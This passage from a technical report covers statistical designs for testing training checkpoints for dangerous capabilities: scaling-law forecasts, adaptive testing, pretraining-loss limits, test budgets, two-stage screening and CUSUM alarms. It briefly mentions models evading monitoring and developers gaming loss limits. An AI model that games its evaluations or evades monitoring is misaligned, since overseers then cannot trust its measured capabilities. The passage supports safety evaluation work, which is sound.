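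The team fitted the law to smaller models and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 points overall and 5.6 points on GSM8K. They also tested the common two-stage method, which uses compute to predict the probability the model assigns to the correct answers, and then predicts the score from that probability. In this comparison, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, against 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-stage method. The two-stage versions sometimes fitted the smaller models better, but errors from the first stage carried over into the second.

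Two of the study's limits matter for dangerous capabilities. The fits used only scores at least 5 points above guessing, so the law can't predict when a skill that still scores zero will appear. The study also covers only pretraining with one recipe, and models trained on a different dataset, C4, scored no better than chance on maths and code.

### Asking each checkpoint the most informative questions

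A question that a checkpoint is almost certain to pass or fail reveals little. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates how informative each question is for a model of a given ability. The version in Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, uses the formula

**P(pass) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))**

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. Adaptive testing then has five steps:

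1. Collect the results of many models on the full test. Hofmann and colleagues used 102 pretrained models from a public leaderboard.
2. Find the values of a and b for each question that best reproduce those results.
3. Ask a new checkpoint one question and estimate θ from the result.
4. Calculate the Fisher information of every unused question, a² × P(1 − P), which measures how much its result would narrow the estimate of θ.
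5. Ask the question with the most information, update θ, and repeat until the budget runs out.

A question that the checkpoint has an even chance of passing provides about 13 times as much information as an equally discriminating question that it has a 2% chance of passing. Doubling a question's discrimination quadruples the information at a given chance of passing, so the method tends to avoid questions that poorly separate strong models from weak ones. Many of the poorly separating questions turned out to have wrong answer keys.

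Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on the pretraining runs of six models, which had 2.8 to 65 billion parameters and 61 to 94 checkpoints each. They measured total variation by adding up the sizes of the score changes between neighbouring checkpoints and dividing by the overall change, so a steady rise gives a value of about 1. They also calculated the rank correlation between scores and training order. The table compares adaptive testing with tinyBenchmarks (2024), which groups similar questions and asks every model the same small selection.

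| Method | Questions per test | Total variation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| tinyBenchmarks | 100 | 30.5 | 0.69 |
| Adaptive testing | 100 | 6.1 | 0.85 |

On MMLU, adaptive testing used a fiftieth as many questions as random selection, yet its scores varied less and better predicted how models would rank on another test of the same ability. Choosing questions adaptively reduced the variation, and scoring models by estimated ability (θ) instead of pass rate improved the prediction.

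The savings depend on good estimates of a and b, which require results from many comparable models. A new test of a dangerous skill rarely has those. The formula also assumes a single ability explains all the results. A checkpoint that has learned one dangerous technique might pass several hard questions while failing easy ones, so θ would represent it badly. And because two checkpoints may get different questions, the developer can't always compare them question by question.

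Methods for shrinking tests, such as carefully choosing a subset of questions, can also increase the variation between training runs with different random seeds, according to a finding by Madaan and colleagues that Hofmann and colleagues cite. Wang's split of the noise suggests that these subsets may also work poorly on agentic tests, because a well-chosen subset reduces question noise, but answer noise depends on the total number of attempts.

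Suppose a developer finds 100 questions that represent a 500-question test perfectly, which removes question noise. If each checkpoint has an answer variance of 0.08 and attempts each question once, the standard error of a paired difference is 4.0 points. On the full 500 questions, answer noise alone would give 1.8 points. Matching that with the subset takes five attempts per question, or 500 attempts per checkpoint, so the subset saves no compute.

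Adaptive testing partly avoids this problem because Fisher information accounts for answer noise. But if results are mostly luck, every question has low discrimination and few are worth choosing. Five of the six tests in the adaptive experiments were multiple-choice, which software usually scores without sampling. The improvement would probably be smaller on agentic tasks.

### Pretraining loss

Among precise measures of a pretraining checkpoint, loss on text held out of training takes the least compute. Loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −log P over all the tokens in that text, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Every token provides a graded result, and the model doesn't have to generate any text. If per-token values are independent and have a standard deviation of 2, a million tokens give a standard error of 0.002. Tokens from the same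 document are correlated, which makes the real error larger, but much of that error cancels when two checkpoints are compared on the same text.

In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 as part of his case for using loss to compare developers. The data cover 13 models, with loss measured on held-out text from OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

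The acceleration may partly be an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility, and that OpenAI says it had little held-out data. He also mentions a concern that the graph doesn't correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. Mowshowitz himself doubts that the graph's shape is an artefact.

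Differences in how models split text into tokens are a bigger problem when comparing models from different companies. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models find a text equally probable but one splits it into 25% more tokens, that model's loss per token is 20% lower. Measuring bits per byte would remove this difference, provided both companies used the same text.

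Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he argues that a limit based on loss would miss progress from reinforcement learning. His evidence includes GPT-4o and o3, which Lorica also cites. The table gives more of his figures from a Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The capability index is Anthropic's version of an index described in the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. That index uses item response theory to combine many tests into a single score.

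| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan argues, as reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

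Kaplan also objects that a company could change its training in ways that worsen the measured loss without weakening the model. He adds that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Besides loss, he wants developers to track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

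The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had raised similar problems two days earlier in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). In its extreme example of gaming, a model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think auditors would catch such a crude trick but might miss subtler ones. They also think it plausible that further training would be enough to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. Even so, they support a limit on loss as one part of a wider set of rules.

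Most of this dispute concerns rules that would bind rival companies. A developer comparing checkpoints from its own pretraining run can keep the text and the tokens fixed and has no reason to game the result. The objection about reinforcement learning still applies, because pretraining loss would have shown almost no change during the later training of o1 and o3, while the capability index rose by 15 to 22 points.

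### What a precise proxy reveals about a dangerous skill

Overall loss is a poor proxy for a narrow skill because it averages over all kinds of text. If one token in 100,000 comes from a description of a working cyberattack, and a checkpoint's loss on those tokens falls by 1.0, its overall loss falls by only 0.00001, far below a standard error of 0.002.

The developer can measure dangerous capability more closely by scoring bits per byte on correct solutions to dangerous tasks. An improvement shows that the model assigns higher probability to those particular solutions, which could reflect growing skill or similar text in the training data. The score can also miss real progress, because after reinforcement learning an agent may pass more tasks using methods that aren't in the reference solutions.

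Turning a proxy into a pass rate adds an error that more computing time can't remove. If forecasts from a proxy have a typical error of 5 percentage points, each is about as precise as a direct test of 64 questions at a pass rate of 20%. Krajewski and colleagues got smaller errors on most ordinary tests, but they could check their law against many models with well-measured scores. A developer has no such scores to fit for a skill that every earlier model lacked.

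A sharp fall in loss is therefore a good reason to run direct tests, but a steady loss doesn't justify skipping them. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki adds that he doesn't know what those capabilities will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet.

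## Is it better to test many checkpoints roughly or a few precisely?

A developer who tests m checkpoints on n questions each, with K attempts per question, makes m × n × K attempts. Each checkpoint also has a fixed cost, because someone has to load the model and may have to give it brief instruction training before the test. If F is this fixed cost, measured in attempts, the total budget is

**B = m × (F + nK)**

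The best way to divide B depends on whether the developer wants to estimate a trend, find a sudden jump, or compare one checkpoint with a capability threshold.

Suppose we have a total of 2,000 attempts, with one attempt per question and no fixed overhead. A dense plan tests 20 checkpoints on 100 questions each, and a sparse plan tests 4 checkpoints on 500 questions each. Both space their checkpoints evenly from the start to the end of the run. The pass rate is near 20%, so each attempt has a variance of 0.16, and every checkpoint gets fresh questions, so the errors are independent. With checkpoint noise of τ = 1 point, the standard error of one score is √(0.16/100 + 0.01²), or 4.1 points, in the dense plan and √(0.16/500 + 0.01²), or 2.0 points, in the sparse plan.

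### Estimating a trend

If the pass rate rises steadily, the developer can fit a straight line through the scores and read off the total change from the first checkpoint to the last. When each score has standard error s, the variance of that change is

**s² × 12(m − 1)/(m(m + 1))**

| | Dense plan (20 × 100) | Sparse plan (4 × 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one score, τ = 1 point | 4.1 points | 2.0 points |
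| Standard error of the total change, τ = 1 point | 3.0 points | 2.7 points |
| Standard error of one score, τ = 3 points | 5.0 points | 3.5 points |
| Standard error of the total change, τ = 3 points | 3.7 points | 4.7 points |

The sparse plan is slightly better when τ is 1 point and clearly worse when τ is 3 points. To see why, write s² as 0.16m/B + τ² and split the variance of the total change into two parts:

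**(12 × 0.16/B) × (m − 1)/(m + 1) + 12τ² × (m − 1)/(m(m + 1))**

The first part comes from question and answer noise and depends mostly on the total number of attempts, which is the same in both plans. The sparse plan has a small advantage, 5.8 squared points against 8.7, because it makes half of its attempts at the two ends of the run, where they help most in estimating the slope.

The second part comes from checkpoint noise, which only more checkpoints can average out. It is 1.8τ² in the sparse plan and 0.54τ² in the dense one. At τ = 1 point, this difference is too small to cancel the sparse plan's advantage, but at τ = 3 points it is nine times as large, and the dense plan is better. The two plans are equally good when τ is about 1.5 points, so a developer needs at least a rough estimate of τ before choosing.

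If the trend is a straight line, bunching the tests at the ends is better than either plan. Ten 100-question tests near the start and ten near the end give a standard error of 1.8 points when τ is 1 point and 2.2 points when τ is 3. The checkpoints in each bunch must be far enough apart for their noise to be independent. But this design can't show whether the rise was steady or sudden, or whether the pass rate rose and fell again in the middle.

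Testing many checkpoints can still leave the trend in doubt if the total testing budget is small. *Automated Proving of Shannon-Type Entropy Inequalities via Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes a run with ten evenly spaced checkpoints, each tested on 30 problems. Those at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the run passed 21, 22, 24, 23 and 25 problems. A line fitted to these five scores rises by 12 percentage points, with a standard error of about 10 points if the errors are independent. The team set the length of its later training runs at 60% of the schedule, partly because later checkpoints searched less efficiently, and the pass counts alone would not have justified any particular length.

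### The fixed cost of each checkpoint

Without a fixed cost, a developer estimating a trend over many checkpoints should give each one as few questions as possible, because every extra checkpoint averages out some checkpoint noise. A fixed cost changes this. For a large number of checkpoints, the variance of the trend is proportional to (0.16/n + τ²)/m, and the developer can afford m = B/(F + n) checkpoints. The variance is then lowest when

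**n = √(0.16 × F)/τ**

with τ written as a fraction. If preparing a checkpoint costs as much as 50 attempts, the best test has about 280 questions when τ is 1 point and 94 when τ is 3 points. If preparation costs as much as 500 attempts, the figures rise to about 890 and 300.

Clinical trials of group therapy involve the same trade-off, since each group adds a cost beyond the cost per patient. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* handles uncertainty about the variances by planning for their largest plausible values. In the running example, where τ is between 1 and 3 points, this rule favours the dense plan, because the standard error for the total change is at worst 3.7 points under the dense plan and 4.7 under the sparse plan.

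### When checkpoints share questions

Few developers have 2,000 separate agentic questions, so most give every checkpoint the same test. The errors are then correlated, because an unusually hard set of questions lowers every score.

Sharing questions across checkpoints makes estimates of a trend more precise and the dense plan more attractive. If each question's difficulty shifts all the scores equally, question noise cancels from the slope, and the variance per attempt falls from 0.16 to 0.08 under the default split. With τ = 1 point, both plans then have a standard error of about 2.2 points for the total change. With τ = 3 points, the standard error is 3.0 points for the dense plan and 4.4 for the sparse plan.

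Testing checkpoints on the same questions makes an estimate of their average performance level less precise. Averaging five neighbouring checkpoints gives a standard error of 1.8 points if each has its own 100 questions, but 3.1 points if all are tested on the same 100. A developer with a bank of 500 questions can rotate through it, using a different fifth for each of five successive checkpoints. Any five neighbours then cover the whole bank, and the developer can still make a paired comparison between each checkpoint and the one five places earlier, which had the same questions. But neighbouring checkpoints no longer share questions, so comparisons between them again include noise from the choice of questions.

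When a test is shortened so that it can be run on many checkpoints, the choice of questions also matters. Qiu simulated 40-task versions of SWE-bench Verified. Taking 20 tasks from each of two software projects was only about as precise as drawing 26 tasks at random, while taking 5 from each of eight projects was slightly more precise than drawing 40 at random. Variances from ten earlier submissions predicted these effects to within 3% for a typical new system, and three submissions worked nearly as well. Results from earlier checkpoints or models could be used in the same way. But drawing projects with equal probability lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points, because it changed the mix of tasks. This matters when comparing a score with a threshold, but less when measuring a trend if every checkpoint gets the same mix.

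### Dividing attempts within one test

As long as unused questions remain, a new question improves the estimate of a pass rate at least as much as another attempt at an old one. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examined how to divide a budget among questions, prompt wordings, and repeated attempts. On a 200-question sample of MMLU, questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the recommended plan used every question before adding new wordings. With one prompt and one attempt per question, the error stopped falling once the questions ran out.

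Repeated attempts help more with comparing checkpoints on a shared test than with estimating a single checkpoint's score. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) tested 16 checkpoints from each training run on 96 household-task games, with 8 attempts per game, or 12,288 attempts per run. Assuming the default split and a pass rate of 80%, making 8 attempts per game instead of one would reduce the standard error of a single score only from 4.1 to 3.1 points. But it would reduce the answer noise, which usually dominates a paired comparison, from 2.9 to 1.0 points.

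The number of attempts can also differ between questions. *Position* (2025) suggests Neyman allocation, a method from survey statistics that divides attempts in proportion to each question's standard deviation:

**attempts at question i = B × σᵢ/(σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σₙ)**

Here B is the number of attempts available for the test, and σᵢ is how much the result varies between attempts at question i. A question with a 50% pass rate gets 3.6 times as many attempts as one with a 2% pass rate. Because σᵢ is unknown in advance, the method starts with a few attempts at every question to estimate it.

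*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that noise from a small pilot can make this method less efficient than equal allocation. Suppose every question has a 20% pass rate and gets two pilot attempts. Both attempts fail on 64% of questions, so their estimated σᵢ is zero and they get no further attempts. Questions with one pass and one failure get many more attempts, which pull their scores down from 50% towards 20%. Averaging all the questions then gives a pass rate of 10% to 12%. Equal allocation avoids this error, which is dangerous when the aim is to notice a skill that a model is just acquiring.

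*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that attempts some tasks repeatedly and uses disagreements between the attempts to bound the estimation error, so the confidence interval narrows when the attempts mostly agree. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the method beat uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, each with 1,100 outputs. The median interval was 30.6% narrower, roughly the reduction expected from doubling the number of attempts.

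### Finding a sudden jump

Now suppose the pass rate is flat except for a sudden 10-point jump. Still assuming a variance of 0.16 per attempt, the table shows the average z-score the jump would produce and the chance that a comparison is significant at the usual threshold of 1.96.

| Comparison | z-score, τ = 1 point | Power, τ = 1 point | z-score, τ = 3 points | Power, τ = 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
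| Dense plan, two neighbours | 1.7 | 40% | 1.4 | 29% |
| Sparse plan, two neighbours | 3.5 | 93% | 2.0 | 53% |
| Dense plan, five checkpoints on each side | 3.8 | 97% | 3.2 | 89% |

Comparing two neighbouring checkpoints in the dense plan usually misses the jump. Pooling five checkpoints on each side of the jump makes the dense plan more powerful than the sparse one, especially when checkpoint noise is high, but the fifth checkpoint after the jump arrives 21% to 26% of the run later. The sparse plan's tests are a third of the run apart, so a jump just after one test can't be detected until a third of the run later. On average, though, the next sparse test comes 17% of the run after the jump, sooner than the fifth dense checkpoint.

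The dense plan can detect a jump faster if the developer averages many checkpoints before the jump and only a few after it. Suppose τ is 1 point and ten checkpoints before the jump all have the same underlying pass rate. Comparing their average with the first checkpoint after the jump gives a z-score of 2.3 and a power of 64%. Power rises to 88% with two checkpoints after the jump, the second of which arrives within 11% of the run, and to 96% with three. For a developer who needs to react quickly, this is the strongest argument for dense testing, but it depends on a stable baseline. If the pass rate was already rising, the ten-checkpoint average understates the current rate, and steady progress can look like a jump.

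These calculations also assume that the developer knows where to divide the checkpoints. A developer who tries every possible division is more likely to get a large z-score by chance, so an alarm that runs during training needs a stricter cut-off.

Some developers test frequently only at the start of training. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) ran evaluations every 10 training steps early in reinforcement learning, when performance often changes fastest, and less often afterwards. The paper warns that the later part of each curve may miss short-lived changes. This schedule saves money in a study of how quickly models learn, but it would be poorly suited to monitoring for dangerous skills, which may first appear late in training.

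### Locating a jump afterwards

Saved checkpoints allow a developer to go back and test more of them. Lan, Banerjee and Michailidis (2009), in *Change-point estimation under adaptive sampling*, studied this kind of search. One of their examples is a simulated queue in which customers' average delay jumps when the load reaches about 80%, and each measurement requires simulating half a million customers. Their method has two stages:

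1. Spend part of the budget on measurements across the whole range, and estimate where the jump is.
2. Spend the rest in a narrow window around that estimate, and estimate the location again.

With n measurements in total, the error in the location shrinks in proportion to 1/n if they cover the whole range evenly. With two stages, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1 + γ), where γ is between 0 and 1 and describes how quickly the window narrows as n grows.

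The improvement is modest for a budget of 2,000 attempts. A developer could first test four checkpoints on 250 questions each, which gives a 10-point jump a z-score of about 2.6 when τ is 1 point. If these tests identify the third of the run that contains the jump, the other 1,000 attempts cover ten more checkpoints within it, at 100 questions each. The gaps between those checkpoints are 3.0% of the run, compared with 5.3% in the dense plan.

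Knowing when a jump happened helps the developer work out which training data caused it and which checkpoints need stronger security. But the search can't shorten the delay before the developer first notices the jump. Lan and colleagues contrast their problem with live detection, where measurements arrive in order and the aim is to raise an alarm quickly.

### Judging one checkpoint

If a developer wants to compare one particular checkpoint with a capability threshold, checkpoint noise doesn't matter, and the best plan is to test only that checkpoint. Using all 2,000 attempts on different questions makes it possible to detect a distance of 2.5 points from the threshold with 80% power, compared with 5 points for 500 questions and 11 for 100. But the developer then learns little about the other checkpoints, any of which might have crossed the threshold earlier.

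Choosing the best of several checkpoints requires less precision than judging one against a threshold. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) examined 60 runs that trained models on maths problems. They selected the best checkpoint in each run using either 32 questions or about 310, then measured its accuracy on separate questions. The checkpoints selected with the larger test were only 0.32 points more accurate. In a second experiment, on common-sense questions, selecting with 1,024 questions instead of 32 improved accuracy by 0.87 points.

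The selected checkpoint was not clearly better than the final one in either experiment. Checkpoints within a run were fairly similar, with a median gap of 3.5 points between best and worst across a slightly larger set of runs, so picking the wrong one usually lowered performance only slightly. A mistake about whether a checkpoint has crossed a capability threshold can have far more serious consequences. A developer who tests roughly should therefore keep some of the budget for a precise test of any checkpoint that comes close to a threshold.

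### Models that combine neighbouring checkpoints

A statistical model can use scores from neighbouring checkpoints to improve the estimate for each one, which is called borrowing strength. This makes the estimates from testing many checkpoints more precise as long as capability changes the way the model assumes, but a real jump in capability usually breaks that assumption.

The simplest way to smooth scores across checkpoints is a moving average. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) adds up the passes and attempts in a window centred on each training step, so steps with more attempts count for more. Heineman and colleagues used an exponential moving average, which gives older scores steadily less weight. At almost every point in training, the smoothed scores of partly trained models predicted the models' final ranking better than single-checkpoint scores did.

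Smoothing makes a sudden jump look gradual. If the average covers the latest five checkpoints, a 10-point jump appears as five successive 2-point rises. A centred five-checkpoint window also makes the jump appear to begin two checkpoints early, and the developer can't calculate the centred average for the two newest checkpoints.

**Fitted curves.** *No Second Run* (2026) fits a curve to each model's scores at successive checkpoints, with one parameter for the starting level and another for how quickly the model learns from more data. Such a curve cannot represent a jump. Suppose the pass rate is flat for ten checkpoints, then jumps by 10 points and stays there for the next ten. A straight line fitted to the first 11 checkpoints is only 3.2 points above the old level at the eleventh. A line fitted to all 20 overstates the total change, putting it at 14 points.

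The shape of the curve can also come from earlier training runs. *Predictable Scaling* (2026) averages 9 or 13 past curves, depending on the task, and measures how deviations from that average at one stage of training correlate with deviations at another. It uses these patterns to predict the rest of a new curve, and rejects the prediction if its estimated uncertainty is too large relative to the predicted value. The forecast can only combine patterns from earlier runs, so it treats a jump mostly as noise if none of those runs had a similar one. The uncertainty check may not catch this error, because in a standard model of this kind the estimated uncertainty depends on when in training the measurements were taken and doesn't increase when their values are surprising.

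**Hierarchical Bayesian models.** These models estimate each checkpoint's pass rate and the overall trend together. They pull each score towards the trend, and pull harder when the score is noisy. If true pass rates vary around a known trend with standard deviation τ, the weight on a checkpoint's own score is

**τ²/(τ² + 0.16/n)**

The table shows how much of a 10-point deviation from the trend would remain in the estimate for the first checkpoint after a jump.

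| Questions | τ = 1 point | τ = 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 points | 3.6 points |
| 500 | 2.4 points | 7.4 points |

With 100 questions and low checkpoint noise, the statistical model discards almost all of the jump. That is reasonable if deviations of 10 points essentially never happen, but the developer is testing to find out whether one has happened. A model that allows for occasional large changes would discard less. Either way, the developer should report the raw score beside the adjusted one.

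Hierarchical models can also save attempts by indicating when to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) presents optstop, a method for deciding when to stop based on how precise the estimates already are. The savings can be large when pass rates differ, because reaching a standard error of 2 percentage points takes 400 questions at a pass rate of 20% but only about 49 at 2%. At a 2% pass rate, though, that standard error is as large as the pass rate itself, so a developer testing for a rare dangerous skill should set the required precision with the threshold in mind.

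A **change-point model** assumes that the pass rate stays level, jumps, and stays level again. To fit the model, software tries every possible position for the jump, averages the scores on each side, and chooses the position where the scores vary least around those averages. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) applies change-point methods to a language model's checkpoints to find when the model began to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

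This kind of model represents a jump well, but it can also detect a jump when the rise is steady. If the pass rate rises evenly by 10 points over the 20 dense checkpoints, the second half averages 5.3 points higher than the first, which gives a z-score of 2.9 when τ is 1 point. Noise also causes mistakes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which looked for accelerations in AI progress across many models, reports that its detection method often gave false positives on artificial data.

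It makes sense to fit both a smooth curve and a change-point model, because the curve can hide real jumps and the change-point model can show jumps that didn't happen. If the two fits differ on the latest checkpoints, the developer can test those checkpoints again on fresh questions to find out which is right.

### Screening first, then testing precisely

A two-stage design runs a rough test on every checkpoint and a precise test only on those that look suspicious. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) recommends a similar approach for regulation under the EU AI Act, in which evaluators start with tests that need few resources and move to more demanding ones if the results are unclear or suggest a higher risk.

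Their example is a model that might find and exploit unknown flaws in software. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of three tests, shows the model which pieces of code contain the flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but success is only a weak sign of danger. If the model succeeds, the evaluators could move on to BountyBench, which is more realistic, or CyberGym, which covers more flaws and appears to cost the most. A good screening test is easier than the real task, so it rarely misses a dangerous model.

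A checkpoint has to fail the screen's "looks safe" mark before it reaches the precise test, so the power of the whole design is

**overall power = power of the screen × power of the precise test among checkpoints that the screen flags**

Medical screening shows how retesting only the positive results can miss more true cases. If two independent tests each detect 90% of cases, and doctors give the second only to people who test positive on the first, together they detect 81%. In *A Cost-Effective Two-Step Approach for Multi-Cancer Early Detection in High-Risk Populations*, adding a second blood test reduced false positives from 9.0% to 0.7% of people without cancer, but it also reduced the share of cancers detected from 49.9% to 39.9%. Even a perfect second test could not have raised that share above 49.9%.

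In the running example, suppose the screen gives each of the 20 checkpoints 50 fresh questions, which takes 1,000 attempts. A checkpoint that answers enough of them correctly gets a precise test on another 500 questions. The table leaves out checkpoint noise and shows how the result depends on the score required for the precise test.

| Passes out of 50 needed to trigger | Chance of triggering at a true 20% | Chance of triggering at a true 30% | Average attempts if all 20 checkpoints stay at 20% |
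|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 42% | 92% | about 5,160 |
| 13 | 19% | 78% | about 2,860 |
| 14 | 11% | 67% | about 2,110 |
| 15 | 6% | 55% | about 1,610 |

The precise test detects a rise from 20% to 30% more than 99% of the time, so the overall power depends almost entirely on the screen. Adding questions to the precise test would barely increase it. To increase power, the developer has to either lower the screen's pass mark, which means running the precise test on more checkpoints, or lengthen the screen.

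Despite this limit, the two-stage design detects the rise more often than the dense plan with about the same amount of testing. With a mark of 14, it detects the rise 67% of the time and has a false-alarm rate of about 0.3% per checkpoint. The dense plan's single 100-question test has the same false-alarm rate with a mark of 32 passes, but it detects the rise only 37% of the time.

A lasting rise also gives the screen several chances to detect it. If each checkpoint gets fresh questions, the screen flags at least one of the first three checkpoints after the rise 96% of the time. Reusing the same 50 questions makes this less likely, because a set that happens to miss the new skill will miss it at every checkpoint. If the screen measures the wrong skill and a dangerous gain leaves the screening score at 20%, the checkpoint triggers the precise test only 11% of the time at a mark of 14, the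 same rate as a checkpoint without the gain.

The precise test should use new questions, and the developer should not include the screening results in the final score. Checkpoints with a true pass rate of 20% that trigger the precise test by luck, at a mark of 14, have an average screening score of about 30%. Including those scores would bring back the error that the second test is supposed to remove.

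A developer also needs to run the precise test on some checkpoints that the screen did not flag, to learn how often the screen misses something. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) combines frequent, scalable evaluations with periodic "deeper dives" that validate them.

While the precise test is running, the developer can take temporary precautions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded to preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. After making that judgement on August 7, OpenAI began monitoring all use of Astra with tools and required its strictest security for work involving the model. Reversible precautions make a sensitive screen more practical, because a false alarm then causes some delay and uses some computing time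 instead of ending a training run.

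## How should an alarm rule work when many checkpoints are tested?

If a developer tests 20 checkpoints, each with a 5% false-alarm rate and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Comparing all 20 with the same earlier checkpoint lowers this to about 42%, because the comparisons share that checkpoint's error. But the false alarms then tend to occur together, since if the earlier checkpoint scores low by chance, most of the later ones look better by comparison.

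The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each is allowed 5%/20, or 0.25%, and the chance of at least one false alarm stays at or below 5% regardless of how the errors are related. In the sample-size formula, z_{α/2} rises from 1.96 to 3.02, so 80% power requires about 1.9 times as many questions. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% then takes 240 questions instead of 126. With only 100 questions, the correction reduces the power to detect that rise from 71% to 30%.

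Further comparisons add less to the number of questions needed. Testing ten dangerous skills at each of 20 checkpoints makes 200 comparisons, and correcting for all of them takes 2.6 times as many questions as a single comparison. The larger drawback is that the Bonferroni correction tests each checkpoint separately, so it doesn't use the fact that a lasting rise leaves some evidence in every later score.

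### The highest score is too high

If all 20 checkpoints have a true pass rate of 20% and each is tested on a separate set of 100 questions, the best score will average about 27.5%, or 7.5 points too high. That gap is about 1.9 standard errors, which is how far the highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is above the mean on average.

Giving every checkpoint the same questions reduces this bias, because an easy set raises every score instead of helping one checkpoint win. Under the default split between question and answer noise, selection then adds about 5.3 points instead of 7.5. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) measured the effect by choosing the best of eight configurations of a small language model on MMLU-Pro. When all eight shared 64 questions, the winning score was 3.1 points too high on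 average. When each had its own 8 questions, it was 18.9 points too high. Part of that gap arises because sharing gave each configuration eight times as many questions, which alone would shrink the errors by a factor of 2.8.

Public leaderboards have the same problem. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, 79.2%, was about 0.9 points too high. Of the 13 increases in the record during 2025, 7 were smaller than that. To estimate this bias, they repeatedly drew random samples of 268 of the 500 tasks, found the winner in each sample, and measured how far its score there exceeded its score on the full test. They then scaled the excess down to allow for the smaller samples. Across 14 benchmarks, the corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

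The method was checked by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. A developer with spare questions can skip the correction and rescore the best checkpoint on questions that weren't used to choose it.

Scores that set off an alarm are too high for the same reason as the screening scores that trigger a precise test. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports that when a candidate's true value is one standard error below the bar, the scores that clear the bar are 1.53 standard errors too high on average. That is about 6 points in the running example.

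### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small departures from the expected score until they amount to strong evidence. E. S. Page devised it in 1954 for factory inspection. The version for detecting rises works as follows:

1. Choose an allowance k and an alarm limit h, and set the running total C to zero.
2. For each new checkpoint, calculate z, its score minus the expected score, divided by the standard error.
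3. Add z − k to C. If the result is negative, reset C to zero.
4. Raise an alarm if C exceeds h.

The allowance stops ordinary noise from building up. Developers usually set k to half the rise they want to detect quickly, measured in standard errors. The reset to zero prevents a long run of low scores from hiding a later rise.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, uses simulated measurements with an expected value of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. After the seventh measurement, the true mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations. The chart uses k = 0.5 and h = 5.

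| Measurement | Value | z | Running total C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2 | −1.96 | 0 |
| 2 | 56.2 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 51.2 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 60.7 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 45.2 | −0.95 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 49.8 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.98 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 (alarm) |

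The alarm comes at the twelfth measurement, the fifth after the rise. Every value is less than 2.2 standard deviations above 50, so testing each one alone against the usual limit of three standard deviations would not have detected the rise.

The chart gives only a rough date for the change. A common estimate is the point where C last rose above zero. In this example, that point is the second measurement, which is six measurements too early because C never quite returned to zero before the real rise.

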